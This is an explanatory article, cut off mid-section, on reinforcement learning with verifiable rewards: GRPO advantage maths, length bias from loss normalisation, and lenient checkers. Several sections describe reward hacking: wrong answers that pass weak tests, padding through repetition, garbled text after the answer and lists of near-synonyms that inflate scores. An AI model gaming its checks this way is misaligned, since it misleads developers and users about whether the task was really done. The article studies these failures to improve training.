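# Length bias and lenient checkers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

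## How an automatic check becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts a question several times, an automatic check determines which attempts are rewarded, and training makes responses like those more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method famous. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that RLVR now underlies most open reasoning models.

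The method has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. However, models trained this way often write far more than a question needs, and some learn to produce wrong answers that pass the check. Looking closely at a single training step makes both problems easier to understand.

### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over responses. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and sampling one token after another produces a complete response. A response sampled during training is called a rollout. Because sampling is random, the same question yields different rollouts, some right and some wrong.

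In each training step, a checker (most papers call it a verifier) gives every rollout a reward, usually 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An algorithm then uses the rewards to adjust the policy's parameters slightly, and the updated policy generates later rollouts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions.

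Checkers come in three kinds. The simplest matches answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The policy writes out its working and puts the final number in a box. A short program extracts that number and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77, whatever the rest of the response contains. For programming questions, the checker runs tests instead. Lambert's example asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the checker runs the submitted code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and checks that it returns 0, 1 and 55. The third kind, a model judge, is for answers with too many acceptable wordings for either method. A second language model reads the response beside the reference answer and judges whether they agree, so it can reward "myocardial infarction" when the reference answer to a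 medical question is "heart attack".

A reward of 1 carries little information by itself. On an easy question every rollout earns it, while on a hard one a single success is worth a good deal. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore scores each rollout against the others for the same question. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward for that purpose and saves the memory and computation. The resulting score is the advantage:

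Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four rollouts for the prime-number question end in 77, 78 (the policy counted 1 as a prime), 75 (it left out 2) and 58 (it stopped at 17). The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
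| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 77 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 78 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 75 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 58 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

With one success and three failures, software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation gets 0.5, and advantages of 1.5 for the success and −0.5 for each failure. The ratio between the advantages is the same either way. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage with the larger magnitude, so with three successes and one failure, each success gets 0.58 and the failure gets −1.73.

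A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of a rollout, so filler tokens become more or less likely along with the tokens that carried the argument. To limit these changes, GRPO clips how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective, and the original version also penalizes drift from a frozen reference copy of the model (the KL penalty). The original formula also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which affects how long responses become.

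Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the exact size of the update for 0-or-1 rewards, ignoring clipping, the KL penalty and length. In the example, the accepted rollout has weight 1.73/4 = 0.433, and the three rejected ones have a combined weight of 3 × 0.58/4, which is also 0.433. The update is therefore the direction that makes the accepted rollout more likely, minus the average direction that makes the rejected ones more likely, all multiplied by 0.433. This factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With k accepted rollouts out of G, it is √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest for an even split.

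It is zero at k = 0 and k = G. The advantage formula gives the same result. If all rewards in a group are equal, each equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the group contributes no gradient. (The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it.) The policy would therefore learn nothing from the prime-number question if all four answers were wrong or all four were right.

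Unanimous groups are common. If the policy succeeds on a question with probability p, all G rollouts succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question that the policy solves 5% of the time, a group of eight is unanimous about 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous across the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a collection with recorded solve rates. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones.

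Training can therefore reinforce only what the policy already produces now and then, whether correct solutions or tricks that pass the check.

### What the checker gets wrong

The advantage formula uses only the checker's verdicts, whether or not they are right. If the checker accepts just one rollout in a group of four, that rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 even if it is wrong, and the other three each get −0.58 even if they are correct.

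A false positive, or accepted error, is a wrong response that the checker accepts. For example, a function that returns n for inputs below 2 and 55 for everything else passes all three of Lambert's Fibonacci tests. A false negative is a correct response that the checker rejects, as when the answer key has "0.5", the response has "1/2" and the checker compares strings. The rates of both errors vary widely between checkers.

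Whether a response counts as wrong depends on what the designer wanted. For example, a rollout summing the primes below 20 might list them as 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19. It omits 2 and 7 and includes 9, which is not prime, but the errors cancel and the sum is still 77, the correct answer. Accepting this response is right if the goal is a correct final answer, but it is a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi point out for correct answers reached through flawed steps. To find out how often a checker errs, researchers need to audit it against an oracle, which is a more trusted measure of correctness, such as a larger set of tests or human review.

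Only some false positives are dangerous in training. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which depend on nothing in the response except whether it is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some feature such as a format or a keyword. Systematic false positives are exploitable errors because a policy can learn to cause them, unlike random ones, if it produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

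The main concern is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes this precise by assuming a checker that accepts every correct response, so that its only mistakes are false positives. The average reward is then the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error, and the hacked share is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of responses at the start of training and 70% later, while the hacked share rises from 10% to 50%. The reward rises by 20 points, but correct responses fall from 45% of the total to 35%. If the hacked share rose only to 30%, the reward would rise by the same amount, but correct responses would rise to 49%. A growing hacked share therefore does not always mean that the policy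 is getting worse at the task.

Length also affects the reward through the token cap, the maximum length of a response in training. The trainer truncates, or cuts off, anything longer. A truncated response has usually not reached its final answer, so an answer matcher has nothing to match and the response fails, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Trainers often penalize truncated responses further. Tulu 3 gave −10 to any response that did not end by itself, compared with 10 for a correct answer. Caps have grown quickly, from 1,024 tokens for DeepSeekMath in early 2024 to 32,768 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which DeepSeek raised to 65,536 after step 8,200.

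### Why exact checks looked safe

Length had already caused problems in an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response they would prefer, and the policy is trained to raise the predicted score. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), Shen, Zheng and colleagues scored 4,000 responses with a standard reward model and found that the scores rose strongly with length.

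In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent progress length explained. On WebGPT, a set of human-judged answers to open-ended questions, reinforcement learning increased the average response from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only responses of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, about half remained. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content and rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Simulated annotators judged the comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may favour length too.

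An exact check seemed to remove the cause of length bias, because a correct final answer earns the same reward after 40 tokens as after 4,000. The check also stays the same however much the policy changes, whereas a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. It needed them to make the final R1 model helpful in general conversation, but it limited preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

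Many writers went further and treated the problem as solved. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, wrote that RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking", on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Andrej Karpathy, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, described the rewards as "objective (non-gameable)" and said this allowed much longer training. Lambert's textbook remarked in passing that models are robust to over-optimization in mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) was more careful. It still presented the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage, but it named one remaining failure, which is that incorrect solutions can pass the check.

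That exception is a large one. The Fibonacci function that returns 55 for almost everything passes without tricking the compiler, because there are too few tests. Confidence in automatic checkers nevertheless changed how people trained. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, dropped the KL penalty because they reasoned that a rule-based checker, unlike a reward model, stays accurate when the policy drifts. Tulu 3 had already reported that average scores across a wide set of evaluations usually fell as its trainers weakened the penalty and the policy moved further from its starting point. This was damage to other abilities and says little about wrong answers that checkers accept, but it showed that unlimited training could do harm even with an exact reward.

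Responses grew longer again with R1-Zero, whose average response went from hundreds of tokens to thousands over training, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Since there was no reward model to explain the growth, it was natural to conclude that the model was learning to think. DeepSeek described the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation" and pointed to a sudden rise in the word "wait" as the model reconsidered its steps. Others took the same view. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), for example, credits RLVR with encouraging more deliberative reasoning through longer chains of thought.

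DeepSeek reported that both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the trainers doubled the token cap, so at least part of the growth in length depended on a setting they chose. The jump in accuracy suggests that some of the extra room was useful. Liu and colleagues put 500 mathematics questions to the base model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero, and found that its responses contained a fair amount of "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected in this way more often, but responses with such reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Liu and colleagues also suspected that the loss formula caused some of the lengthening.

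So it is unclear how much of the growth in length comes from problems that need more working, and how much from the loss formula, the reward and the cap. It is also unclear which wrong responses a checker accepts in practice, and whether training makes the policy produce more of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a disagreement on this last question between work that finds RLVR robust to false positives, with any hacking inherited from the base model, and work that finds training amplifies hacking.

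## How the loss formula favours long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues traced part of the growth in response length to a factor in the GRPO objective that divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. This division weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer.

### The division by length

Without the KL penalty, the quantity that GRPO maximizes is

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

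Here |oᵢ| is the length of rollout oᵢ in tokens, and G and Aᵢ are the group size and the advantage, as before. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. Clipping removes any benefit from moving this ratio more than ε away from 1, and ε is usually 0.2. Before the first update on a batch, the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1, so the gradient is

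∇J = (1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ∇ log π(oᵢₜ)

The sample-level loss averages over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts. Each token therefore has weight Aᵢ/(G|oᵢ|), and every rollout counts equally regardless of length.

Suppose that the correct rollout for the prime-number question has 200 tokens and the three wrong ones have 100, 400 and 1,000.

| Rollout | Tokens | Advantage | Weight of each token (thousandths) |
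| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 200 | 1.73 | 2.17 |
| Wrong | 100 | −0.58 | −1.44 |
| Wrong | 400 | −0.58 | −0.36 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.58 | −0.14 |

Training pushes each token of the 1,000-token wrong answer down a tenth as hard as each token of the 100-token one. Dividing by length also favours shorter correct answers. If a second correct rollout had 800 tokens, training would push each of its tokens up a quarter as hard as each token of the 200-token correct answer.

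These weights affect response length because the model ends a response by generating an end-of-response token. That token has the same weight as every other token in its rollout, so training discourages ending a wrong answer after 100 tokens ten times as strongly as ending one after 1,000.

### The gradient without the division

To show that the division does not belong, Liu and colleagues started from the goal of training, which is to maximize the expected reward E[R(o)]. Its gradient is E[R(o) ∇ log π(o)], and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the token in question. (The probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1, so the gradient of that sum is zero.) With the group's mean reward as the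 baseline, the estimate becomes

(1/G) Σᵢ (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) Σₜ ∇ log π(oᵢₜ)

Including the rollout's own reward in the mean multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, which is the same for every rollout. Neither the length nor the standard deviation appears anywhere.

Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the balance between questions. A question that the policy solves once in 16 attempts has 48% of the weight of one that it solves in half its attempts, compared with 23% without this division. Dividing by length distorts the balance between responses to the same question. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". In code, the trainer adds up the token losses and divides by a constant, such as the token cap, rather than by each response's length.

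PPO's objective sums over tokens without dividing by response length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where every sequence fills a context of the same size, so dividing by length only rescales the loss. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero had both reproduced R1-Zero's growth in length with PPO. Because their code also divided by length, these results are weaker evidence that the growth did not depend on GRPO.

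Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open base model, on competition problems from the MATH dataset, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses grew longer at first as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses under GRPO kept growing, while Dr. GRPO restrained the growth. Accuracy on five benchmarks held up under Dr. GRPO, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters and extra pretraining in mathematics showed the same contrast in length. The late growth under GRPO is length inflation, since it brought little reward. The early growth also appeared without the division, so something else must have caused at least part of it. (Dr. GRPO removes two terms at once, but only the length term distinguishes between long and short responses to the same question.)

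Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, measured the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. They trained the same base model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Under GRPO, correct answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer. In another run, where the model learned only from its own correct answers, wrong answers stayed about as long as correct ones.

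That comparison suggests that the updates on wrong rollouts are the cause, as the formula predicts. However, as a model improves, a larger share of its remaining errors comes from hard puzzles, which may lead to longer attempts anyway. The run that used only correct answers does not fully control for this, because it solved only 54% of the test puzzles, against 71% for GRPO, and so was still failing on easier ones.

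### Other ways to weight tokens

*DAPO*, which appeared in the same month as Dr. GRPO, also attributes unhealthy growth in length to sample-level averaging. It argues that averaging gives each token of a long answer a small weight, so the policy learns too little from good long solutions and is barely penalised for long stretches of gibberish or repetition. DAPO therefore uses a token-level loss, which adds up the losses of all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens. In the prime-number example, that total is 1,700, so every token of a wrong answer has a weight of −0.34 thousandths, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000, and every token of the correct answer has a weight of 1.02 thousandths. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the change made length grow more steadily but added only one percentage point on AIME 2024.

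Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, put these losses into a single formula. Each one adds up the token losses, divides by the group's total number of tokens and multiplies rollout i by a weight f. If μ is the mean length in the group, the weights are:

- GRPO: f = μ/|oᵢ|
- DAPO: f = 1
- Dr. GRPO: f = μ

The formula omits Dr. GRPO's change to the advantage. Since μ is the same for every rollout in a group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO treat long and short responses to the same question alike. They differ across questions, because Dr. GRPO gives more total weight to questions with long responses.

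Their own method, λ-GRPO, learns the weight during training. It standardizes each length within the group, compresses the result into a number hᵢ close to 1, and raises it to a power λ. A softmax then turns these values into weights that add up to G. At λ = 0 all rollouts have the same weight, a positive λ favours the tokens of long responses, and a negative λ favours those of short ones. The effect is mild. In the prime-number example with λ = 1, a token in the 1,000-token answer would have about 1.3 times the weight of a token in the 100-token answer, whereas under GRPO it would have a tenth of the weight.

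On Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, λ-GRPO beat GRPO by 1.9, 1.0 and 1.7 points in average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks. It is less clear whether λ-GRPO removes the length bias. Training adjusts λ to raise the objective, which rises whenever weight moves away from rollouts with negative advantages. In the example, the longest rollout is wrong, so the gradient would lower λ and weaken the penalty on that answer, which GRPO already penalises too lightly.

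Dividing by response length can also shorten responses, as another variant, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), shows. GSPO replaces the per-token probability ratios with one ratio for the whole response, which makes training more stable for mixture-of-experts models (which activate only some of their parameters for each token). This ratio is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, all raised to the power 1/|oᵢ|. Differentiating it brings the factor 1/|oᵢ| back into the gradient.

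Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, keeping everything else the same. Responses grew longer under GRPO but became drastically shorter under GSPO. They attribute the drop to clipping. GSPO clips entire responses, and the usual settings let the probability ratio rise further than it can fall, so wrong rollouts reach their limit sooner and drop out of the update. Correct rollouts then dominate the update, and dividing the loss by response length favours the short ones.

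LUSPO multiplies each rollout's loss term by the rollout's length, which cancels the formula's division by length. With this change, average responses on validation questions grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 6,757 to 11,014 for one with 30 billion. Accuracy also rose, with the smaller model's average over four mathematics benchmarks going from 37.3% to 41.3%. Dr. GRPO removed the same division, but its responses became shorter. Dividing by length can raise or lower average length, depending on whether correct or wrong rollouts dominate the update.

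### The case against the token-level sum

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, blame the opposite choice. They trained a trillion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, at first using a token-level sum with no divisor. Base models tend to give short answers, so they wanted long correct responses to provide a stronger training signal. Responses did get longer, but they kept growing even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. Tang and colleagues call this "length inertia".

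They tested different losses and token caps on a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters. Raising the cap from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but improved the reward only marginally. Responses grew much longer with a token-level loss but stayed about the same length with a sample-level loss. They then fine-tuned the trillion-parameter base model on shortened versions of its own solutions, and went back to dividing the loss by response length for the next stage of the run.

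The comparisons between the two kinds of loss point in different directions:

| Source | Model | Length with division by each response's own length | Length without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Keeps growing as the reward levels off | Growth restrained |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | Unhealthy growth | Steadier growth |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 680–700 tokens | 660–690 tokens |
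| Liu, Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 tokens (GSPO) | 3,940 tokens (LUSPO) |
| Tang and colleagues | Ling-2.5-flash, 104B | Flat | Marked growth |

Tang and colleagues attribute the growth to the token-level loss, which they say gives longer sequences more credit, so the model learns that writing more is a safer way to collect reward. This describes only correct rollouts. Under an undivided sum, a long correct response pushes the policy towards it harder than a short one does, but a long wrong response also pushes the policy away harder. Reward also does not accumulate with length. Apart from the standard deviation, the undivided sum is the plain policy gradient that Liu and colleagues derived, and it favours length only if length raises the expected reward.

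To make the difference exact, suppose the policy ends its response after each token with a fixed probability h, so that the mean length is 1/h. The derivative of a rollout's log-probability with respect to the log-odds of stopping is 1 − h|oᵢ|, which is positive for rollouts shorter than the mean and negative for longer ones. Now consider only wrong rollouts, which all have the same negative advantage. Under the undivided sum, their average effect on h is proportional to the average of 1 − h|oᵢ|, which is zero, so on average they make responses neither longer nor shorter.

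Dividing by length changes the term to 1/|oᵢ| − h. Its average is the mean of the reciprocal lengths minus the reciprocal of the mean length, which is never negative. For wrong rollouts of 100, 400 and 1,000 tokens, the mean reciprocal is 0.0045 and the reciprocal of the mean is 0.0020. Wrong rollouts have a negative advantage, so the term always pushes against stopping, and it pushes harder the more the lengths vary. For correct rollouts, it always pushes towards stopping sooner. The sample-level loss therefore has a length bias in the strict sense for both wrong and correct rollouts, while the undivided sum has none.

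If correct and wrong rollouts share the same h, their relative lengths determine whether the loss lengthens or shortens responses. The undivided sum lengthens responses when correct rollouts are longer on average than wrong ones, and shortens them when correct rollouts are shorter. The sample-level loss compares the average reciprocals of the lengths, so very short rollouts have most of the influence. In the prime-number group, the correct rollout has 200 tokens and the wrong ones average 500, so both losses push towards shorter responses. If the shortest wrong answer had 50 tokens instead of 100, the sample-level loss would push towards longer responses, while the undivided sum would still push towards shorter ones.

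This could reconcile much of the evidence. The long samples that worried DAPO's trainers were often gibberish, which is usually wrong and which a token-level loss penalizes in full. In Ring-Zero's first stage, the base model rarely worked through problems step by step. If the rollouts that did so were both longer and more often correct, the undivided sum would have preserved their full advantage, while sample-level averaging would have reduced it. The lengths of correct and wrong rollouts in that stage would show whether this was the case. Liu, Yin and colleagues provide some support: the collapse under GSPO disappeared when they added a set of harder mathematics problems to the training data. Longer reasoning now led to correct answers more often, although the loss was the same.

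The correct and the wrong rollouts in a group always have equal total weight. If length is unrelated to correctness, the two halves of the bias therefore cancel on average in the simple model, whatever the share of correct rollouts. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that high accuracy shortens responses under a sample-level loss and low accuracy lengthens them. Accuracy does matter if the policy behaves differently on attempts that are going wrong, for example by starting over. Wrong answers can then lengthen while correct ones shorten, and the average length follows whichever kind is more common.

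The normalizing constant explains less of the growth in length. Dr. GRPO divides the summed loss by a fixed number and Ring-Zero's first stage doesn't divide it at all, which is equivalent to a change in the learning rate. Both treat length in the same way, yet length levelled off in one case and kept growing in the other, so the formula alone cannot have caused the growth. DAPO's divisor does change how much weight each question gets relative to the others. Without a divisor, questions that draw long responses dominate the batch. If those are the hard questions on which extended reasoning helps, the policy may come to produce longer responses in general.

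Such a habit would also explain length inertia on easy questions. A group whose answers all receive the same reward contributes nothing to the reward gradient, so any growth in answer length on fully solved questions must come from updates on other questions. The training stage also matters, because the habit helps a base model begin to reason but becomes wasteful once the model reasons at length on everything.

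In Tang and colleagues' test, sample-level averaging kept length flat, but it did so by weakening the signal from every long response, good or bad. Accuracy still improved after the switch, from 88.1% to 92.5% on AIME 2026. Liu and colleagues would predict longer wrong answers, but Ring-Zero's efficiency measure would not show this because it includes only tokens in correct solutions.

### How large the bias is

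Liu, Yin and colleagues call the effect of dividing by response length in ordinary GRPO "not very significant", because correct and wrong rollouts roughly balance within each update. They consider it serious only in GSPO, where clipping upsets this balance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this: response lengths under GRPO and DAPO differed by only about 10 to 20 tokens, out of nearly 700. However, their runs lasted only 160 steps and capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which left little room for a difference to build up.

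Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, report a similarly small effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Between step 100 of GRPO training and a late stage, the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, or 5%, while the average correct answer stayed at 212. The direction fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. They measured only the first 100 test questions, and GRPO solves more than 80% of the full test set, so the later average probably comes from 20 or fewer wrong answers. GSM8K is also a poor test for the bias, because the bias grows with variation in answer length, and short problems leave little room for lengths to vary.

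Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long solutions by imitating DeepSeek-R1. In one pair of runs, they updated the model only on wrong rollouts, which should bring out the lengthening half of the bias with nothing to offset it. Removing the bias with Liu and colleagues' method changed accuracy from 35.0% to 33.2% on AIME 2024, and from 68.8% to 68.3% on AMC 2023, an easier competition.

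They also scored each model with its output limited to 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768, which lowers a model's score more if it needs long responses to reach its answers. Under the shorter limit, the model trained with the division lost 5.3 points on AIME and 4.8 on AMC, while the model trained without it lost 4.9 and 4.2. If the division had greatly lengthened correct solutions, the difference between these losses should have been larger. The test doesn't measure the length of answers that are wrong under both limits, where most of the growth should occur according to the theory.

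## When the reward itself pays for more tokens

An unbiased gradient follows the expected reward, so it still lengthens responses if longer ones score higher. Sometimes this is because the extra reasoning produces more correct answers. But a longer response can also score higher when its answer is no better, either because the designer rewarded length directly or because the scoring rule gives longer responses more chances to earn credit.

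### Rewards that include length

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, started with a reward that ignored length. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on long solutions from a stronger model, and then trained them with PPO and a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Responses grew until they reached the limit of the context window, about 16,000 tokens, and training accuracy fell. (The trainers used OpenRLHF, one of the PPO implementations in which Liu and colleagues found the division by length, so the loss may have contributed.)

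To control the growth, Yeo and colleagues designed the cosine reward. Let s = ½(1 + cos(πL/L_max)), where L is the length of the response and L_max is the token cap. This quantity falls smoothly from 1 for an empty response to 0 at the cap. In their main runs, a correct answer earned 1 + s, a wrong answer earned −10s, and a response that reached the cap earned −10. With their cap of 14,336 tokens, the rewards were:

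| Length in tokens | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

Below the cap, a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. Correct answers get a higher reward when they are shorter, and wrong answers get a smaller penalty when they are longer. The smaller penalty was meant to make the model think longer when it was unlikely to be right.

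At first, length and training accuracy were more stable than under the plain reward, and benchmark results improved. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The word "alternatively", which Yeo and colleagues used as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became less frequent.

The formula explains why hard questions were affected most. Suppose that the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, however much it writes. Its expected reward is

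p(1 + s) − 10(1 − p)s = p + (11p − 10)s

Since s falls as the response gets longer, padding raises the expected reward whenever p is below 10/11, or about 91%, and the gain grows as p falls. Lengthening a response from a quarter of the cap to three quarters adds 3.2 to the expected reward on a question the policy solves half the time, and 7.1 on one it never solves. Yeo and colleagues observed the same pattern in training. When accuracy was low, the reward pushed length up more strongly and the model repeated itself more.

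Yeo and colleagues countered this with a repetition penalty, which gives a reward of −0.05 to each token in a 40-token sequence that exactly repeats an earlier one in the response. An extra token in a wrong answer can gain at most about 0.0011 under the cosine reward, so the penalty on a repeated token is at least 45 times the gain, before any discounting. When they trained the Llama model on the cosine reward with and without the penalty, responses were shorter and benchmark results were better with it. The penalty applies only to exact repetition, so a policy could avoid it by restating the same step in new words.

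When the cosine reward for a correct answer rose from 0 to 10 with length, responses grew explosively and the model became worse at finishing within the window. With the wrong-answer reward unchanged, responses were longer when the reward for correct answers ranged from 5 to 6 than when it ranged from 9 to 10. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, since a smaller reward means the model must be more confident before answering is worthwhile. But the break-even point is 91% in both versions, so the incentive to pad does not explain the difference. Another possible reason is that PPO implementations usually rescale advantages, so a larger gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers leaves length with a smaller share of the training signal.

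Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tested a more direct reward for length. They gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and added L/L_max. A correct response always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, but a wrong response still scores higher the longer it is, reaching 0 when it fills the whole window. The cosine reward would have given that same response −10.

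A length term also gives a gradient to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which are common. On questions where every rollout fails, training would then reward length alone. For example, four wrong answers that fill 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the window score −0.9, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6, which gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these advantages are as large as those in a group with both right and wrong answers, and they would be the same if the answers filled only 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%.

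Chen and colleagues also tried to encourage length by choosing what the model learned from. One method used only questions whose correct rollouts were longer on average than the wrong ones. Another used only the longest correct and the shortest wrong rollout for each question, if the correct one was longer. A third left truncated responses out of training. All three methods made responses longer, though the direct length reward had the largest effect. Accuracy fell in each case, and the researchers found by manual inspection that fewer responses finished within the window as length grew.

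The exception was a reward for words associated with reasoning. It counted "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", and gave up to 1 point, with the maximum at 20 such words. Responses also grew longer under this reward, but accuracy did not suffer in the same way. This may be because the bonus stopped growing after 20 of these words, or because the words often accompany real checking. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

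Chen and colleagues concluded that longer responses result from better reasoning and don't cause it. In another run that fits this view, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long solutions by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.7% to 39.3%, while its responses became slightly shorter.

### Text after the answer

Some rewards don't penalize extra tokens. Tang and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and one for following a format, and compared two format rules on their 104-billion-parameter model. The looser rule required the reasoning to be between an opening and a closing tag, and allowed anything afterwards. The stricter rule required tagged reasoning, then a tagged answer, then the end-of-response token.

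Under the looser rule, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The model kept adding garbled text after its answer and never stopped properly. The stricter rule, which gave no credit to responses that failed to stop, prevented this growth.

Tang and colleagues describe the garbled text as an exploit. But responses grew longer without the rise in reward that defines reward hacking, so the extra text seems to have earned no reward. It may simply have gone unpenalized. The token cap normally makes runaway responses fail, but a response that gives its answer before the garbage can hit the cap and still pass. Nothing then counteracts any other pressure towards length. A base model's learned tendency to continue whatever text it is given may be enough to start the growth.

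### Scores that extra words can raise

When an answer is a list, a longer list has more chances to match the reference. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video, with no fixed vocabulary. The trained model produced long lists full of near-synonyms.

The reward compares the model's words with reference labels through emotion wheels, which are charts that group specific emotions under broader ones. It first reduces each word to its base form, merges synonyms and replaces the result with its group on the wheel. It then removes duplicates and computes an F1 score, which balances the share of predicted groups that are right against the share of reference groups that the model found:

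F1 = 2H/(P + Y)

Here P is the number of groups in the prediction, Y is the number in the reference, and H is the number in both. The reward averages this score over five wheels.

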